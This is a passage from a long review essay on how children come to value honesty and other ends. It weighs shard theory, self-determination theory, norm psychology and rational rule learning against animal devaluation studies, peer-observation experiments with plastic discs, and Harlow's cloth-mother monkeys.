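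A reader of Pope and Turner's essay raised a problem that is especially difficult in the case of honesty. People reward what they believe a child has done, so a successful lie can bring the same hug as the truth. Suppose confessing is worth 1 to Nell, a lie that her parents believe is worth 2, and a lie that they see through is worth −3. If they believe a share p of her lies, a lie is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.8. Four-year-olds are poor liars, so honesty brings Nell more reward at first. As she gets better at lying, rewards alone should push her back towards lying.

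Shard theory can explain why Nell stays honest even when lying would benefit her, because the order of experiences matters. If she forms an honesty shard while she is still a bad liar, it can keep her from trying the lies that would later have succeeded, and so from finding out that they work. For this to happen, the shard must be strong enough by the time she becomes a competent liar, and the theory does not specify how strong that is.

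In 2024 a critic with an interest in neuroscience objected that shard theory neglects top-down influences, meaning the effects of conscious thought and deliberate attention. The critic accepted the theory's implication that much of human learning depends on context. For example, a juice box can catch the eye of someone who has often enjoyed juice. But people can also direct their attention on purpose, which neuroscientists associate with a different brain network. Someone may reach for a juice box, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. Someone on a diet may pick water instead, then change their mind again after hearing that diets are bad for mental health. In the critic's view, conscious thought can connect separate experiences into one outlook, and most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them.

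Part of this objection is mistaken, because shard theory does include planning. The health shard, for example, is a deliberate aim that overrides an impulse. The point about instruction is harder to answer. If Nell's grandmother convinces her in one conversation that lying destroys trust, Nell may behave differently from then on, even though she had never been rewarded for acting on that idea. Pope and Turner could reply that the idea affects her behavior through older shards, such as her wish to keep her friends. Rigoli leaves a similar question open, noting that nobody has yet shown that instructions can make people value a neutral outcome for its own sake, since people may follow instructions to gain approval. Other critics ask whether the theory can accommodate genetic influences on values.

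### Taking over a parent's standard

Shard theory has little to say about how Nell sees the rewards and scoldings she gets. For psychologists who study internalisation, this makes much of the difference between a child who merely complies and one who agrees. Ryan and Deci, whose approach is known as self-determination theory, distinguish four ways in which a person can be motivated to do something that is not enjoyable in itself:

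- External regulation: Nell tells the truth because her father takes away her tablet when she lies.
- Introjected regulation: she tells the truth because she would feel guilty otherwise, or because it makes her proud of herself. The pressure now comes from inside, but it still feels like pressure.
- Identified regulation: she tells the truth because she thinks it matters, perhaps because she wants her friends to be able to rely on her.
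- Integrated regulation: her belief in honesty also fits with her other values. She has thought, for instance, about what to do when loyalty to a friend seems to require a lie.

Ryan and Deci say that people don't have to pass through the four types in order, although the types are often presented as a sequence. Nell could identify with honesty from the beginning, or she could lose her belief in it under a controlling teacher and go back to telling the truth only to avoid trouble. On average, though, people's reasons seem to become more internal with age. Ryan and Connell studied schoolchildren's reasons for things such as doing homework, and found that types of reason closer together on a scale from less to more autonomous correlated more strongly. This supports the ordering of the types, but it doesn't show that children move along the scale.

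Children with more introjected reasons put in more effort, but they were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those with more identified reasons enjoyed school more. These are correlations, so children who already liked school may have found it easier to agree with its aims.

In self-determination theory, a child moves along the scale by satisfying three inborn needs. Nell is willing to take on her parents' standard because she feels close to them, which satisfies the need for relatedness. She also needs competence, because it is hard to adopt a standard of honesty without knowing how to own up to something. But closeness and competence may produce only introjection. To make honesty fully her own, she also needs autonomy, which means understanding why honesty matters and feeling that she has some choice. Ryan and Deci cite an experiment in which people internalised the value of a dull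 activity more when the experimenters gave them a good reason for it and supported their autonomy and relatedness. In controlling conditions, people internalised it less, and mostly by introjection.

In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci (2019) apply the same reasoning to parents who show affection only when a child meets their standards. This sets the child's need for closeness against the need for autonomy. With such parents, Nell would probably comply, but through introjection, and her honesty would be a fragile way of protecting her self-esteem. A simple theory of reward would instead recommend the parents' method, because affection is a powerful reward and they give it exactly when the child does what they want.

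Self-determination theory also differs from Allport's account on whether honesty ever becomes an end in itself. Ryan and Deci classify even integrated regulation as extrinsic, because the person still acts for some outcome beyond the act. They reserve "intrinsic" for things people do because they enjoy them. Part of the disagreement is over that word. Nell doesn't enjoy pointing out the shopkeeper's mistake, so her act is not intrinsically motivated in their sense, but she may still want to be honest for no further reason. The rest of the disagreement could be tested. If she values honesty only for its results, she should care less about it once she is convinced that it does nobody any good, whereas an independent motive of the kind Allport described should survive.

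Children can only accept or reject a message they have understood, and parents are not always clear. *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (Grusec and Goodnow, 1994) therefore divides internalisation into two steps: the child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. If Nell's mother shouts "don't you dare lie to me" over a broken cup, Nell may conclude that she should be careful with cups, or that she should lie more skilfully. She would then fail to learn honesty even if she wanted to please her mother.

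Grusec and Goodnow argue that a child is more likely to accept a parent's message if she sees the parent's action as appropriate, has some motive for agreeing, and feels that the value is her own idea. A child who loses her tablet for a month over one fib is likely to resent it, and may reject the message along with the punishment. A quiet conversation in which she works out for herself why her brother was upset could work better, even if her mother steers her to the answer. In Grusec and Goodnow's view, the effect of discipline depends on the misdeed, the parent and the child as well as on the technique. Earlier theorists had long compared techniques such as reasoning and force as if each had a fixed effect.

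Dividing the process in two is useful because each step can fail separately. If a child understands 70 per cent of a parent's messages correctly and accepts 60 per cent of those, the child adopts only 42 per cent as the parent intended, and more persuasion would do nothing for the 30 per cent that the child misread. Whitbeck and Gecas (1988), in *Value attributions and value transmission between parents and children*, found that the values parents and children attributed to one another were more strongly correlated than the values they actually held. Families may therefore overestimate how much they agree. Grusec and Goodnow also point out that parents have other aims, such as protecting the child's self-esteem, and may want the child to go beyond their own position.

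### An inborn system for norms, or a learned one

Nell's parents may not need to teach her honesty if children are built to pick up the rules of their community. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012, first published 2006) proposed that people are born with a mental system for learning these rules. They described a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do. People are motivated to follow it for its own sake, and often get angry at or blame those who break it.

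The system has two parts. An acquisition mechanism picks up signs that a norm exists and infers what it requires. Nell might see her father's disgust when a neighbour lies about a damaged fence, and infer that people must not lie. The mechanism passes the rule to an implementation mechanism, which stores it, makes her want to comply, detects violations and makes her want to punish them. The rule's content comes from her surroundings, so in another society the same system could give her a duty to deceive outsiders. The motive to comply is inborn, so she would need no reward to acquire it.

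Some theorists hold that people have an inborn system that deals only with norms. They point out that every known culture has norms and that children respond to them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult. People also tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and in economic experiments they give money to anonymous strangers they will not meet again. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, sets out this case in detail and agrees that norms are vital to human cooperation, but disputes that the evidence points to such a system.

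One of Heyes's objections to the definition is that it is much less clear what a rule in someone's head is than what a written or spoken rule is. If it is a sentence in the mind, researchers have assumed an answer to the question they set out to investigate, and if it is something else, they have not identified what they want to explain. Heyes prefers to define normativity by behaviour, including complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on what others do.

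In Heyes's own account, people use two kinds of process to deal with norms. The unconscious processes are inborn, but people share them with many other animals and use them for many other purposes. Learning from reward is probably one of them. The explicit processes, which let a person think and argue about what is allowed, are specific to norms, but children learn them from other people. Children build them from reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through years of conversation with adults. Heyes calls the result a cognitive gadget, meaning a mental tool that culture has shaped and passed on. On this account, Nell would learn by ordinary reward to avoid lying, and would learn from her family how to think about whether a particular silence was dishonest.

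Children's early responses to norms don't help much in deciding between the two theories, because a three-year-old has already heard adults say "not like that" many times. A better test would compare children who have heard very different amounts of talk about rules. If Heyes is right, those who have heard little should be noticeably worse at explaining and extending a norm, even if they obey it as well as the others. On Sripada and Stich's theory, any child who can observe a community with norms should develop this ability.

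Generosity between anonymous players in laboratory games is consistent with an inborn motive, because it brings no obvious reward. But the players have spent their lives among people who reward generosity, and they could have learned the motive there and carried it into the laboratory. Heyes explains less about what it is like to feel bound by a norm. Critics said she had neglected the emotional pressure to conform, and she agreed, explaining that it had not been central to the theory she was responding to.

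### Working out the rule

Nell also has to learn what honesty covers. Suppose her parents have told her off several times for saying false things. They might want her never to tell people falsehoods, or never to let people believe them. The broader rule would forbid her to stay silent while her brother takes the blame, or while a shopkeeper gives her too much change. Most people draw a similar distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which some theorists have explained by emotion or by an inborn moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could learn the distinction by reasoning soundly from limited evidence.

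Their explanation uses the size principle, which researchers had already applied to the way children learn words. When a narrow and a broad hypothesis both fit the evidence, the narrow one is more probable, because the evidence would be more of a coincidence if the broad one were true. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to leave someone with a false belief, and four of them involve saying something false. If Nell's scoldings are a random sample of what the rule forbids, any one kind of spoken lie has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. Each scolding for a spoken lie therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 2.5. If Nell started with even odds, the probability of the narrow rule is now:

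| Scoldings, all for spoken lies | Odds, narrow to broad | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 94% |
| 5 | 97.7 | 99% |

The argument depends on how the examples reach the child. Parents notice a false statement more easily than a misleading silence. If they never noticed silences, Nell would hear only about spoken lies whichever rule they had in mind, and the odds would stay even. A child who didn't allow for this difference would become too confident in the narrow rule. At fourteen, Nell treats her silence in the shop as dishonest, so she must have met further examples or reasons since then.

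People seem to need even less evidence than the table implies. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss earlier experiments in which participants saw a single violation, where someone had deliberately caused an outcome. From this, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. They may have been born expecting rules to work like that. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people learn to expect it because most of the rules they meet are of this kind. Similarly, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. Anyone old enough to take part in such an experiment has already met many rules, so the result fits both explanations.

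The same kind of reasoning may explain why people often confine a norm to their own group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir use experiments and computer analyses to argue that learners can acquire such norms without a deep-rooted tribal bias, as long as the evidence they see is consistent with a rule for one group. If everyone Nell sees in trouble for lying has lied to a relative, she may reasonably conclude that the rule applies only to lying to relatives. In *Rational rules*, Nichols bases a wider theory of how people acquire moral systems on this sort of general-purpose learning.

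But people can work out a rule without caring about it. A swindler, for example, has to understand honesty because he needs to know what his victims expect. Rational inference could therefore explain the content of Nell's value but not why she cares about it. In *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, Colombo (2013) sketches an account that combines inference with reinforcement learning, in which people comply with norms because the two systems work together to reduce several kinds of prediction error. On this account, Nell would infer what others expect of her, and reward would give her a reason to do it.

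### Wanting what other people want

Nell might also come to value honesty by watching someone who already does. Her grandfather walks half a mile back to a shop to return money he was given by mistake. She sees no one thank him, and no one rewards her for watching. Rigoli proposes that people can infer another person's goal from such behaviour and adopt it themselves, which he calls imitative incentive learning. In Nell's reward function, the outcome "the shopkeeper has the right money" starts at zero and gains a positive value because she has seen her grandfather pursue it.

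Coming to want what another person wants is easily confused with other kinds of learning from example. If Nell saw the shopkeeper reward her grandfather with chocolate for returning money, she might learn only that honesty gets you chocolate, which would change her beliefs but not her ends. She might return money because she wants to be close to her grandfather, in which case honesty would be a means to an innate social reward. Or she might copy his movements automatically, without any goal. Rigoli thinks none of these explains cases in which people imitate alone and adapt their actions to the other person's aim. He cites Albert Bandura's experiment in which children watched an adult attack a doll and later attacked it themselves, although the adult received no reward and the setting was not social. The children may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and have come to want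 it too.

The doll experiment is weak evidence for this, since the children may have learned only that hitting the doll was possible or allowed. Other studies also have alternative explanations. In one, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more, but only if they already cared about it. Reading about the goal had apparently activated an existing desire rather than created a new one. In another, people made choices on behalf of a partner, learned after each choice what the partner preferred, and then shifted towards those preferences when choosing for themselves. The partner's feedback could have acted as approval, so ordinary reward might explain the shift. In a further experiment without feedback, people were still drawn to options they had seen someone else choose. But those options could pay out money, and participants may have assumed that the other person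 knew which one paid best. Rigoli considers the best evidence so far to be experiments in which children came to work for worthless plastic discs after seeing other children receive them.

He also suggests that evolution might have favoured such learning because people who take on one another's ends share more goals, which makes it worthwhile for them to coordinate. This argument would apply equally to a child who adopted other people's ends to win their approval, so it does not favour his mechanism over the alternatives.

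Rigoli speculates that people come to value tradition by generalising from particular customs they have learned to like. People could come to value honesty, which is also abstract, by generalising from concrete acts such as returning money. By the age of ten, Nell may like returning money, owning up to breakages and playing cards without peeking. If she then infers that what she really cares about is being honest, she has a value that can guide her in new situations, such as filling in a form. But those three likings also fit "doing what grandfather would do" or "keeping out of trouble". To choose between these interpretations, she would need something like the size principle, along with a word such as "honest" that adults already use for the whole group of acts. This step from particular acts to a general value is therefore one of the least secure parts of any theory based on reward.

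### Stages of one process, or rival explanations

Much of what these theorists propose could be true of the same child. At four, Nell might work out from a few scoldings that she must not say false things, and obey because her mother is pleased when she does. At seven, she might feel guilty about a lie that nobody has discovered. At twelve, after a friend deceives her, she might see for herself why trust matters. Rational inference would explain how she learned the rule, shard theory why she first followed it, self-determination theory how her reasons changed, and functional autonomy why she remained honest after leaving home.

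People may become honest in different ways. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* challenges the assumption that a single system or process underlies all adherence to social norms. If that is right, one person may be honest from habit and another from conviction, and evidence for one mechanism will often not rule out the others.

Sripada and Stich's theory conflicts with shard theory over what makes a newly learned rule motivating. Suppose Nell, who is ten, discovers that children at her summer camp never step over a certain rope, and nobody is around to see what she does. If Sripada and Stich are right, recognising the norm should be enough to make her reluctant to step over it. According to shard theory, she should be reluctant only to the extent that the situation resembles earlier ones in which following a rule brought rewards. She has already had thousands of those, so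 both theories predict that she will hesitate. Their predictions differ only for a child with very little experience of rules, which makes the dispute hard to settle with the children researchers usually study.

Theorists also disagree about what happens when parents increase the reward. If Nell's father pays her for every confession, a simple reward theory predicts that she will come to value honesty more. Ryan and Deci would expect her to feel controlled, and to stop confessing when the money stops. A shard theorist could accept their prediction and explain that the payments strengthened the thought of earning money, because Nell was thinking about money when she confessed. But then researchers could not predict which value a child will acquire from the size and timing of a reward alone. They would also have to find out what the child was thinking when the reward arrived.

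## Laboratory tests of whether a means can become an end

We can't tell from Nell's life whether she would value honesty if it had never pleased her mother. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose an object that means nothing to an animal or a child, control what it leads to, and then remove whatever made the object worth having. If the animal or child still works for the object, the object may have become an end. Psychologists have done this mostly with rats, and have run looser versions with people.

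### Animals that worked for tokens

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for white poker chips that they could exchange for food. He trained them on a machine that released a grape each time they lifted a handle, and then replaced the grapes with chips. According to the magazine Natural History, chips motivated them just as well as grapes had, even when the handle was very hard to lift. In 1937 John Cowles reported that chimpanzees that had learned to exchange tokens for food could then learn to tell objects apart with tokens as the only immediate reward. Tokens that had never been paired with food did not have this effect, so the chimpanzees were not just enjoying handling them. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both studies as evidence that chimpanzees can respond to a token much as they respond to food.

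But the chimpanzees could still exchange their tokens for food, so they may have wanted the tokens only as a means of getting it, just as most employees want wages for what they can buy.

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for commercial shows, found that pairing tokens with food could also interfere with the task. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that had to put coins in a box to earn food. It managed with one coin, but when it had two it kept rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began dropping them on the way, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. These problems got worse with practice, even though the animals lost food because of the delays.

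Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs, so the Brelands concluded that the animals were treating the coins like food. Pairing therefore does more than raise or lower an object's value, because an animal's inborn ways of handling food affect what it learns to do with a token. The raccoon looks like Mill's miser, who would rather hold on to money than spend it, but its behaviour shows that instinct can make an animal persist despite a loss, even though such persistence seems a good sign that a means has become an end.

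### Spoiling the original reward

A devaluation test is more informative, but an animal may keep responding because it doesn't know the reward has lost its value. Rigoli describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, apparently because they had never eaten this food on a full stomach and had not learned how little they would want it. When the lever produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. A fair devaluation test therefore has to let the animal learn that the reward is no longer worth having.

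Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, met this requirement with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats sick. As Rigoli recounts, the rats first saw a visual cue before each delivery of sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, so that they came to associate the drink with sickness. Finally, the rats had access to a lever that turned on the cue but never delivered sugar. They pressed it repeatedly, though they would have had no reason to if they had wanted the cue only because it led to sugar.

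Two years later, Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result with flavoured sugar pellets. The experimenters injected one group of rats with lithium chloride immediately after they ate the pellets, and repeated this until the rats refused them. A control group received pellets and injections on alternate days, so they had no reason to connect the two. The experimenters then gave each rat a lever and a chain, with the food cup removed. One turned on the food cue for a second, and the other turned on a comparison cue. The rats worked more for the food cue, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The first comparison involved only 11 rats, too few to rule out a moderate loss of interest, but a further set of rats gave the same result.

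Burke and colleagues also created a cue that seems to have worked purely as a means. Five rats learned that one light came before pellets of one flavour, say grape, and another light came before banana pellets, which they liked equally well. The experimenters then played a sound together with the banana light but delivered grape pellets. The banana light already led the rats to expect something just as good, so the only new thing they could learn from the sound was which flavour was coming. The rats later worked for this sound as much as for an ordinary food cue. But in a related study by the same laboratory, rats stopped working for this type of cue altogether when the experimenters spoiled the food. This makes it harder to argue that rats keep working for ordinary cues only because the devaluation procedure is too weak.

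Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards, learned to expect food after the cue just as well as other rats did. But they worked no harder for that cue than for the comparison cue. Expecting food after a cue is evidently not enough to make a rat work to see the cue.

### A new end, a habit or an old forecast

Rats sometimes keep pressing a lever out of habit. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* describes rats that learned to choose between a saccharin lever and a cocaine lever, and preferred saccharin. After lithium chloride put them off saccharin, they drank about 4 millilitres of it, compared with 27 before. When neither lever delivered anything, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as they had done for many sessions. Habit cannot explain the behaviour of the rats that Burke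 and colleagues tested, because those rats learned to work for the cue only after the food had lost its appeal.

But the rats may have been using an outdated prediction. The cue gained a cached value while the food was still good, and nothing had lowered that value because the rats had not seen the cue since the food was spoiled. Rigoli agrees that the value is cached, but argues that an animal that learns a new action to obtain the cue is treating the cue as worth having, and that this is enough to make it an acquired reward.

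The disagreement is partly about words, but the two descriptions suggest different predictions. If the cue's value is a forecast of reward, it should fall each time the cue appears and nothing follows, whereas a true end should keep its value. In one experiment by Burke and colleagues, the rats' preference for the food cue grew over three days of testing. But three days is a short time, and acquired rewards do eventually fade. The cue therefore seems to have been more than a means to that particular food, though not a permanent end.

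The rats were also hungry, and the experimenters had spoiled only one food. If a rat took the cue as a sign that something edible was coming, it would still have had a reason to work for the cue. Removing the food cup made this explanation less likely but did not rule it out. A stricter test would also remove the rats' hunger, after letting them learn how much they value food when they are full.

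Burke and colleagues explain their result by saying that the cue had come to evoke a good feeling that did not depend on any specific food. The objection that the rats then wanted the feeling and not the cue would apply equally to sugar, which rats presumably also enjoy. By that standard, only a feeling could ever be an end, which is close to the view of Mill's that Moore attacked.

The length of training may matter too. Rigoli notes that actions tend to persist after their reward is devalued if training was long but not if it was short, and that nobody has checked whether the same is true of cues. If it is, a child's liking for praise could come to depend less on treats over the years.

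### Two steps away from food

Robert Rescorla, who co-developed the prediction-error rule, studied what happens when a stimulus is further removed from the original reward. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Rescorla presented a light before food until the animals responded to the light. He then presented a tone before the light, without food, until they responded to the tone as well. When he later made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone.

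The tone had never accompanied food, so the animals may have linked it directly to the excitement that the light caused at the time. That link would survive when the food lost its value. Rats have shown a similar pattern with fear. After seeing a signal for shock many times without the shock, they no longer feared it, but they still feared another signal that had come before it.

Rescorla's result seems to conflict with the devaluation experiments, in which rats kept working for a cue that had directly preceded food. Rigoli reconciles them by suggesting that such a cue is partly a means and partly an end, whereas the more distant tone is purely an end. Rescorla also measured something different, the responses that a stimulus triggers in an animal that expects food. An animal that no longer wants the food has little reason to prepare for it, but it might still like seeing the light. Nobody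 has yet tested whether animals will work for the tone after the food is spoiled, so it may be too early to call the tone an end.

Suppose a child likes gold stars because they came with praise, and likes praise because it came with treats. If the result extends to children, the child might still like the stars after losing interest in treats, even if praise had become less appealing.

Acquired rewards may also come from relief. Rigoli reviews experiments in which animals preferred options that produced a signal that no shock was coming. By the same process, a child might come to want a calm look on a parent's face because it has meant no scolding would follow. But researchers have not yet established whether the animals wanted the signal for itself or only for what it predicted.

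### When a lost value returns

Animals eventually stop working for a cue that no longer leads to anything, but they may still value it, because faded conditioned responses can come back. If a rat has stopped responding to a light in one box, the response may return when the experimenter turns on the light in a different box, an effect psychologists usually call renewal. The response can also return in the original box after a while. Some researchers explain both effects by treating the passage of time as another change of setting. On this explanation, the rat has learned that the light leads to nothing in that box at that time, and it has kept what it learned before.

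Rigoli regards it as an open question whether acquired rewards work like this. If they do, a pupil who stopped caring about gold stars with one teacher might care about them again with the next. That could help explain why values seem to last longer than the prediction-error rule implies.

Even then, renewal would not prove that the stars had become an end, because a pupil who remembered that stars used to lead to treats would have a good reason to try again with a new teacher. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by spoiling the original reward, waiting until an animal stopped working for the cue in one place, and then testing whether it would work for the cue somewhere else.

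### Watching other people

People can also learn about rewards by watching others receive them. In an experiment by Arenson (1976), which Rigoli describes, some children performed an action and then saw a visual cue followed by a reward. Others only watched another child do this, and a control group saw neither the cue nor the reward. Later, both the children who had received the reward and those who had only watched were more likely than the control group to do something that produced the cue alone. Arenson did not test whether the children still wanted the cue after the reward lost its value, so they may have wanted it only because they associated it with the reward.

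In the 1963 version of Albert Bandura's doll experiment, some children watched a film of an adult attacking a doll. Those who saw the adult rewarded went on to attack the doll more than children who had seen no film, and those who saw the adult punished attacked it less. As Rigoli points out, these children needed only to learn what attacking the doll leads to. Greer, Dudek and Chang (2024), in *Observation, Language Learning, and Development*, add that the children probably already knew how to do what they had seen, so the film more likely influenced their behaviour than taught them something new.

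In Bandura's earlier 1961 version, nobody rewarded or punished the adult, so the children may have adopted the adult's goal or just copied the hitting. An experimenter could find out which by giving children a completely different way to damage the doll, such as pulling a cord. Children who had adopted the adult's goal should be willing to use the cord, while those who were copying should prefer to hit.

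Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) called the spread of goals from one person to another "goal contagion". Their story about earning money influenced only readers who already cared about money. A meta-analysis of many such studies by Brohmer and colleagues (2021) found the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive. Even a reliable effect would not show that people had acquired a new end.

In Garvert and colleagues' (2015) experiment, people's preferences shifted towards those of a partner they had made choices for. Participants chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, and they became more or less patient, in line with the partner. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2018) found a similar shift in people's willingness to punish. Rigoli notes that the partner's feedback may have worked as approval. Garvert's participants also wanted money throughout, so the change was in how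 much they minded waiting for it.

Najar and colleagues removed the feedback, but their participants may have followed another person's choices because they assumed this person knew which option paid better. To rule this out, an experimenter would need an object that had never led to anything the participants wanted.

### The plastic discs

In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) used such objects with six children aged three to five. The object was a small plastic disc for five children and a piece of string for the sixth. The experimenters first checked that the children did not already want them. On tasks they had mastered, the children worked for a favourite food but not for discs or string. Discs and string did not help them learn new tasks either, even though an adult corrected their mistakes.

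Each child then did a different task next to a peer. A partition hid the peer's work, but the child could see the peer receive discs or string. The child received none, however well they did. Greer and colleagues report that the children whined, cried, tried to grab the objects or threw their materials, and that the experimenters ignored this. The sessions continued until the child had repeatedly asked for the objects or tried to take them.

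When the experimenters then repeated the original tasks, all six children worked for the discs or string. They also did much better on the new tasks, often performing at or near mastery straight away. Greer and colleagues infer that the children had already learned these answers from the earlier corrections but had not given them when they were offered nothing they wanted in return. This suggests that watching the other child had changed the children's wants more than their knowledge.

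Rigoli interprets the experiment as imitative incentive learning, in which the watching children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and adopted that goal themselves. He argues that the watching children must have wanted the discs as an end, since they had never seen discs lead to anything else. But the partition hid what the peers were doing, so the watching children saw them receiving discs but not necessarily trying to get them. The peers could have received the discs without wanting them, and the experiment did not test whether the watching children had inferred anything about what their peers wanted.

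Greer and colleagues now think the objects probably became desirable because the watching child was denied what the peer received, as happened in every successful version of the experiment. Denial alone is probably not enough, though. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, three preschoolers sat beside an empty chair with a cup of strings or toothpicks in front of it, which they were not allowed to have. The objects became rewards only after the experimenters repeated the procedure with another child in the chair. The empty chair always came first, so the earlier frustration may have contributed to the later effect.

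A third explanation, social comparison, also depends on the presence of another child. A child who sees a classmate receive discs may feel left out or unfairly treated, and may want discs in order to be equal. The discs would then be a means to equal treatment or to status among other children. The whining and grabbing fit this explanation well, but they also fit a simple desire for discs.

The children may also have assumed that the discs had a use. An adult who sees strangers collecting tickets at a fair will probably guess that the tickets can be exchanged for something. Young children who had come across stickers, reward charts or coins might have made the same guess about the discs, even though they had never seen a disc lead to anything.

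Alternatively, the children may have seen the discs as a sign of success. The experimenters gave no praise, but a child could still conclude that discs go to children who do well, and so want one as a form of approval. A later experiment made it less likely that they wanted an adult's approval in particular. No adult was present, and metal washers slid down a chute into a cup in front of the other child. The washers still became rewards for the three four-year-olds who watched, and they remained effective in classroom lessons six to ten weeks later. That lasting effect also makes it less likely that the children felt only a passing jealousy.

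An ordinary devaluation test would not work here, because the discs had no known original reward to devalue. Other changes to the procedure could help distinguish between the explanations, and the table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Why the children wanted discs | If the watching child also received discs | If the child learned that discs buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| They adopted the peer's goal | Discs would still become rewarding | The child would keep working for them |
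| Denial made discs desirable | Discs would gain little value | The child would keep working for them |
| They wanted to be equal to the peer | Discs would gain little value | The child would keep working until the two were equal |
| They assumed that discs had a use | Discs would still become rewarding | The child would stop |
| They took discs as a sign of success | Discs would still become rewarding | The child would keep working for them |

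The first and last explanations lead to the same predictions in the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter could make it obvious that the other child received discs at random. The discs should then no longer be a sign of success, but a child who had adopted the other child's goal should still want them.

The disc experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of adults, because the objects had no value to the children beforehand and gained it without any direct reward. But it included only six children, all with language and developmental delays, which may affect how children learn from others. The sessions also continued until a child showed a desire for the objects, and only then did the final tests begin. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often watching a peer would have this effect in ordinary life, where nobody prolongs the experience until it works.

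Rigoli also cites research in which praise became rewarding for preschool and school-age children through observation. This suggests that some children have to learn to value praise. It does not show that they learn to value approval in general, because a child may want a smile from birth and still need to learn that "good job" means much the same thing.

Who the child watches may also matter. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, note that people are more likely to imitate someone who is similar to them, skilled or of high status, and suggest that they also prefer to adopt such people's goals. The other child in the disc experiments was a peer. If this suggestion is right, the discs should gain less value when a much younger child takes the peer's place. However, social comparison could produce the same result, because children may also care most about keeping up with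 those who resemble them.

Rats may be less inclined to learn this way. In one experiment in *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, when a light came on, rats that had watched a trained rat did not go to the food cup more than comparison rats did, though in some sessions they turned towards the light slightly more. The experiment measured whether the rats expected food, not whether they wanted the light, so it is only roughly comparable to the work with children.

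### Lasting and abstract values

Interest in a metal washer can last ten weeks, but Allport's sailor still longed for the sea long after he had become a banker. To test such a value properly, an experimenter would have to remove everything that had ever supported it and then wait for years. This is possible with a rat that has only learned to connect a light with sugar, but not with approval, which leads to help, affection, work, safety and much else. If praise led to 20 equally good things, spoiling one of them would reduce its worth as a means by only 5 per cent. A person who wanted praise purely as a means would then barely change their behaviour, so they would look just like someone who wanted it for itself.

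Abstract values are harder still to study, but experimenters could partly test Rigoli's idea that people reach them by generalising from particular acts. For honesty, they could reward children for returning a lost toy, admitting a mistake and reporting a score correctly, then test them in a new situation where honesty had never been rewarded. If these children were more honest than children who had received the same rewards for unrelated acts, they would have generalised. But they might have done so because they expected another reward, so the experimenters would also have to make the original rewards undesirable to them before the final test.

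Rigoli and Lennon apply both kinds of learning to a whole society. They suggest that serfs in medieval France came to value obedience partly because their lord punished disobedience and partly because they saw other serfs obey. This is plausible, but the experiences they list are hypothetical, and a serf who feared the lord could have obeyed all his life without valuing obedience.

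## Experiments on when children begin to care how they are judged

Adults have been smiling at a child for years by the time she is old enough to work for plastic discs in an experiment. An experiment at that age can't show whether she needed those smiles to start caring about approval, so developmental psychologists have looked for the earliest signs that children care about it. They have to distinguish this from the wish to be close to people and from the enjoyment of attention, both of which appear earlier.

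### Closeness without food

In most families the person who feeds a baby also holds it, so it is hard to tell whether feeding or holding makes the baby love her. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, separated the two in an experiment with newborn monkeys. While raising monkeys on bottles, he had noticed that they clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff changed the pads. He then built two kinds of heated artificial mother, one covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other made of bare wire mesh. Eight infants each lived with one mother of each kind. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother.

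Harlow's infant monkeys preferred the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing, whether they fed from her or from the wire mother. Those that fed from the wire mother spent less and less time with her, although they should have grown fonder of her with each meal if affection came from food. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they went to the cloth mother whichever figure had fed them. He also put four of them in a strange room full of objects. When the cloth mother was there, they clutched her at first and later made short trips to explore. When she was absent, they often froze, rocked or screamed, and the wire mother did not calm them.

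Harlow argued that rewards derived from food fade soon after the food stops, whereas affection lasts. He took the first four infant monkeys away from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months. For the next six months, they still opened a door more often to look at the cloth mother than to look at the wire one.

These results are strong evidence that food was not the source of the attachment, but learning could still have played a part. Monkeys that had grown up without an artificial mother were no calmer in the strange room with the cloth mother than without it. Softness alone did not comfort them, so the other infants had probably learned to find comfort in a figure they had held for months. This fits the learning theorists' reply that soft contact is itself an innate reward. The cloth mother never looked pleased or displeased with what an infant did, so the experiment is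 more relevant to the need for closeness than to the wish for approval.

### Responses that shape what babies do
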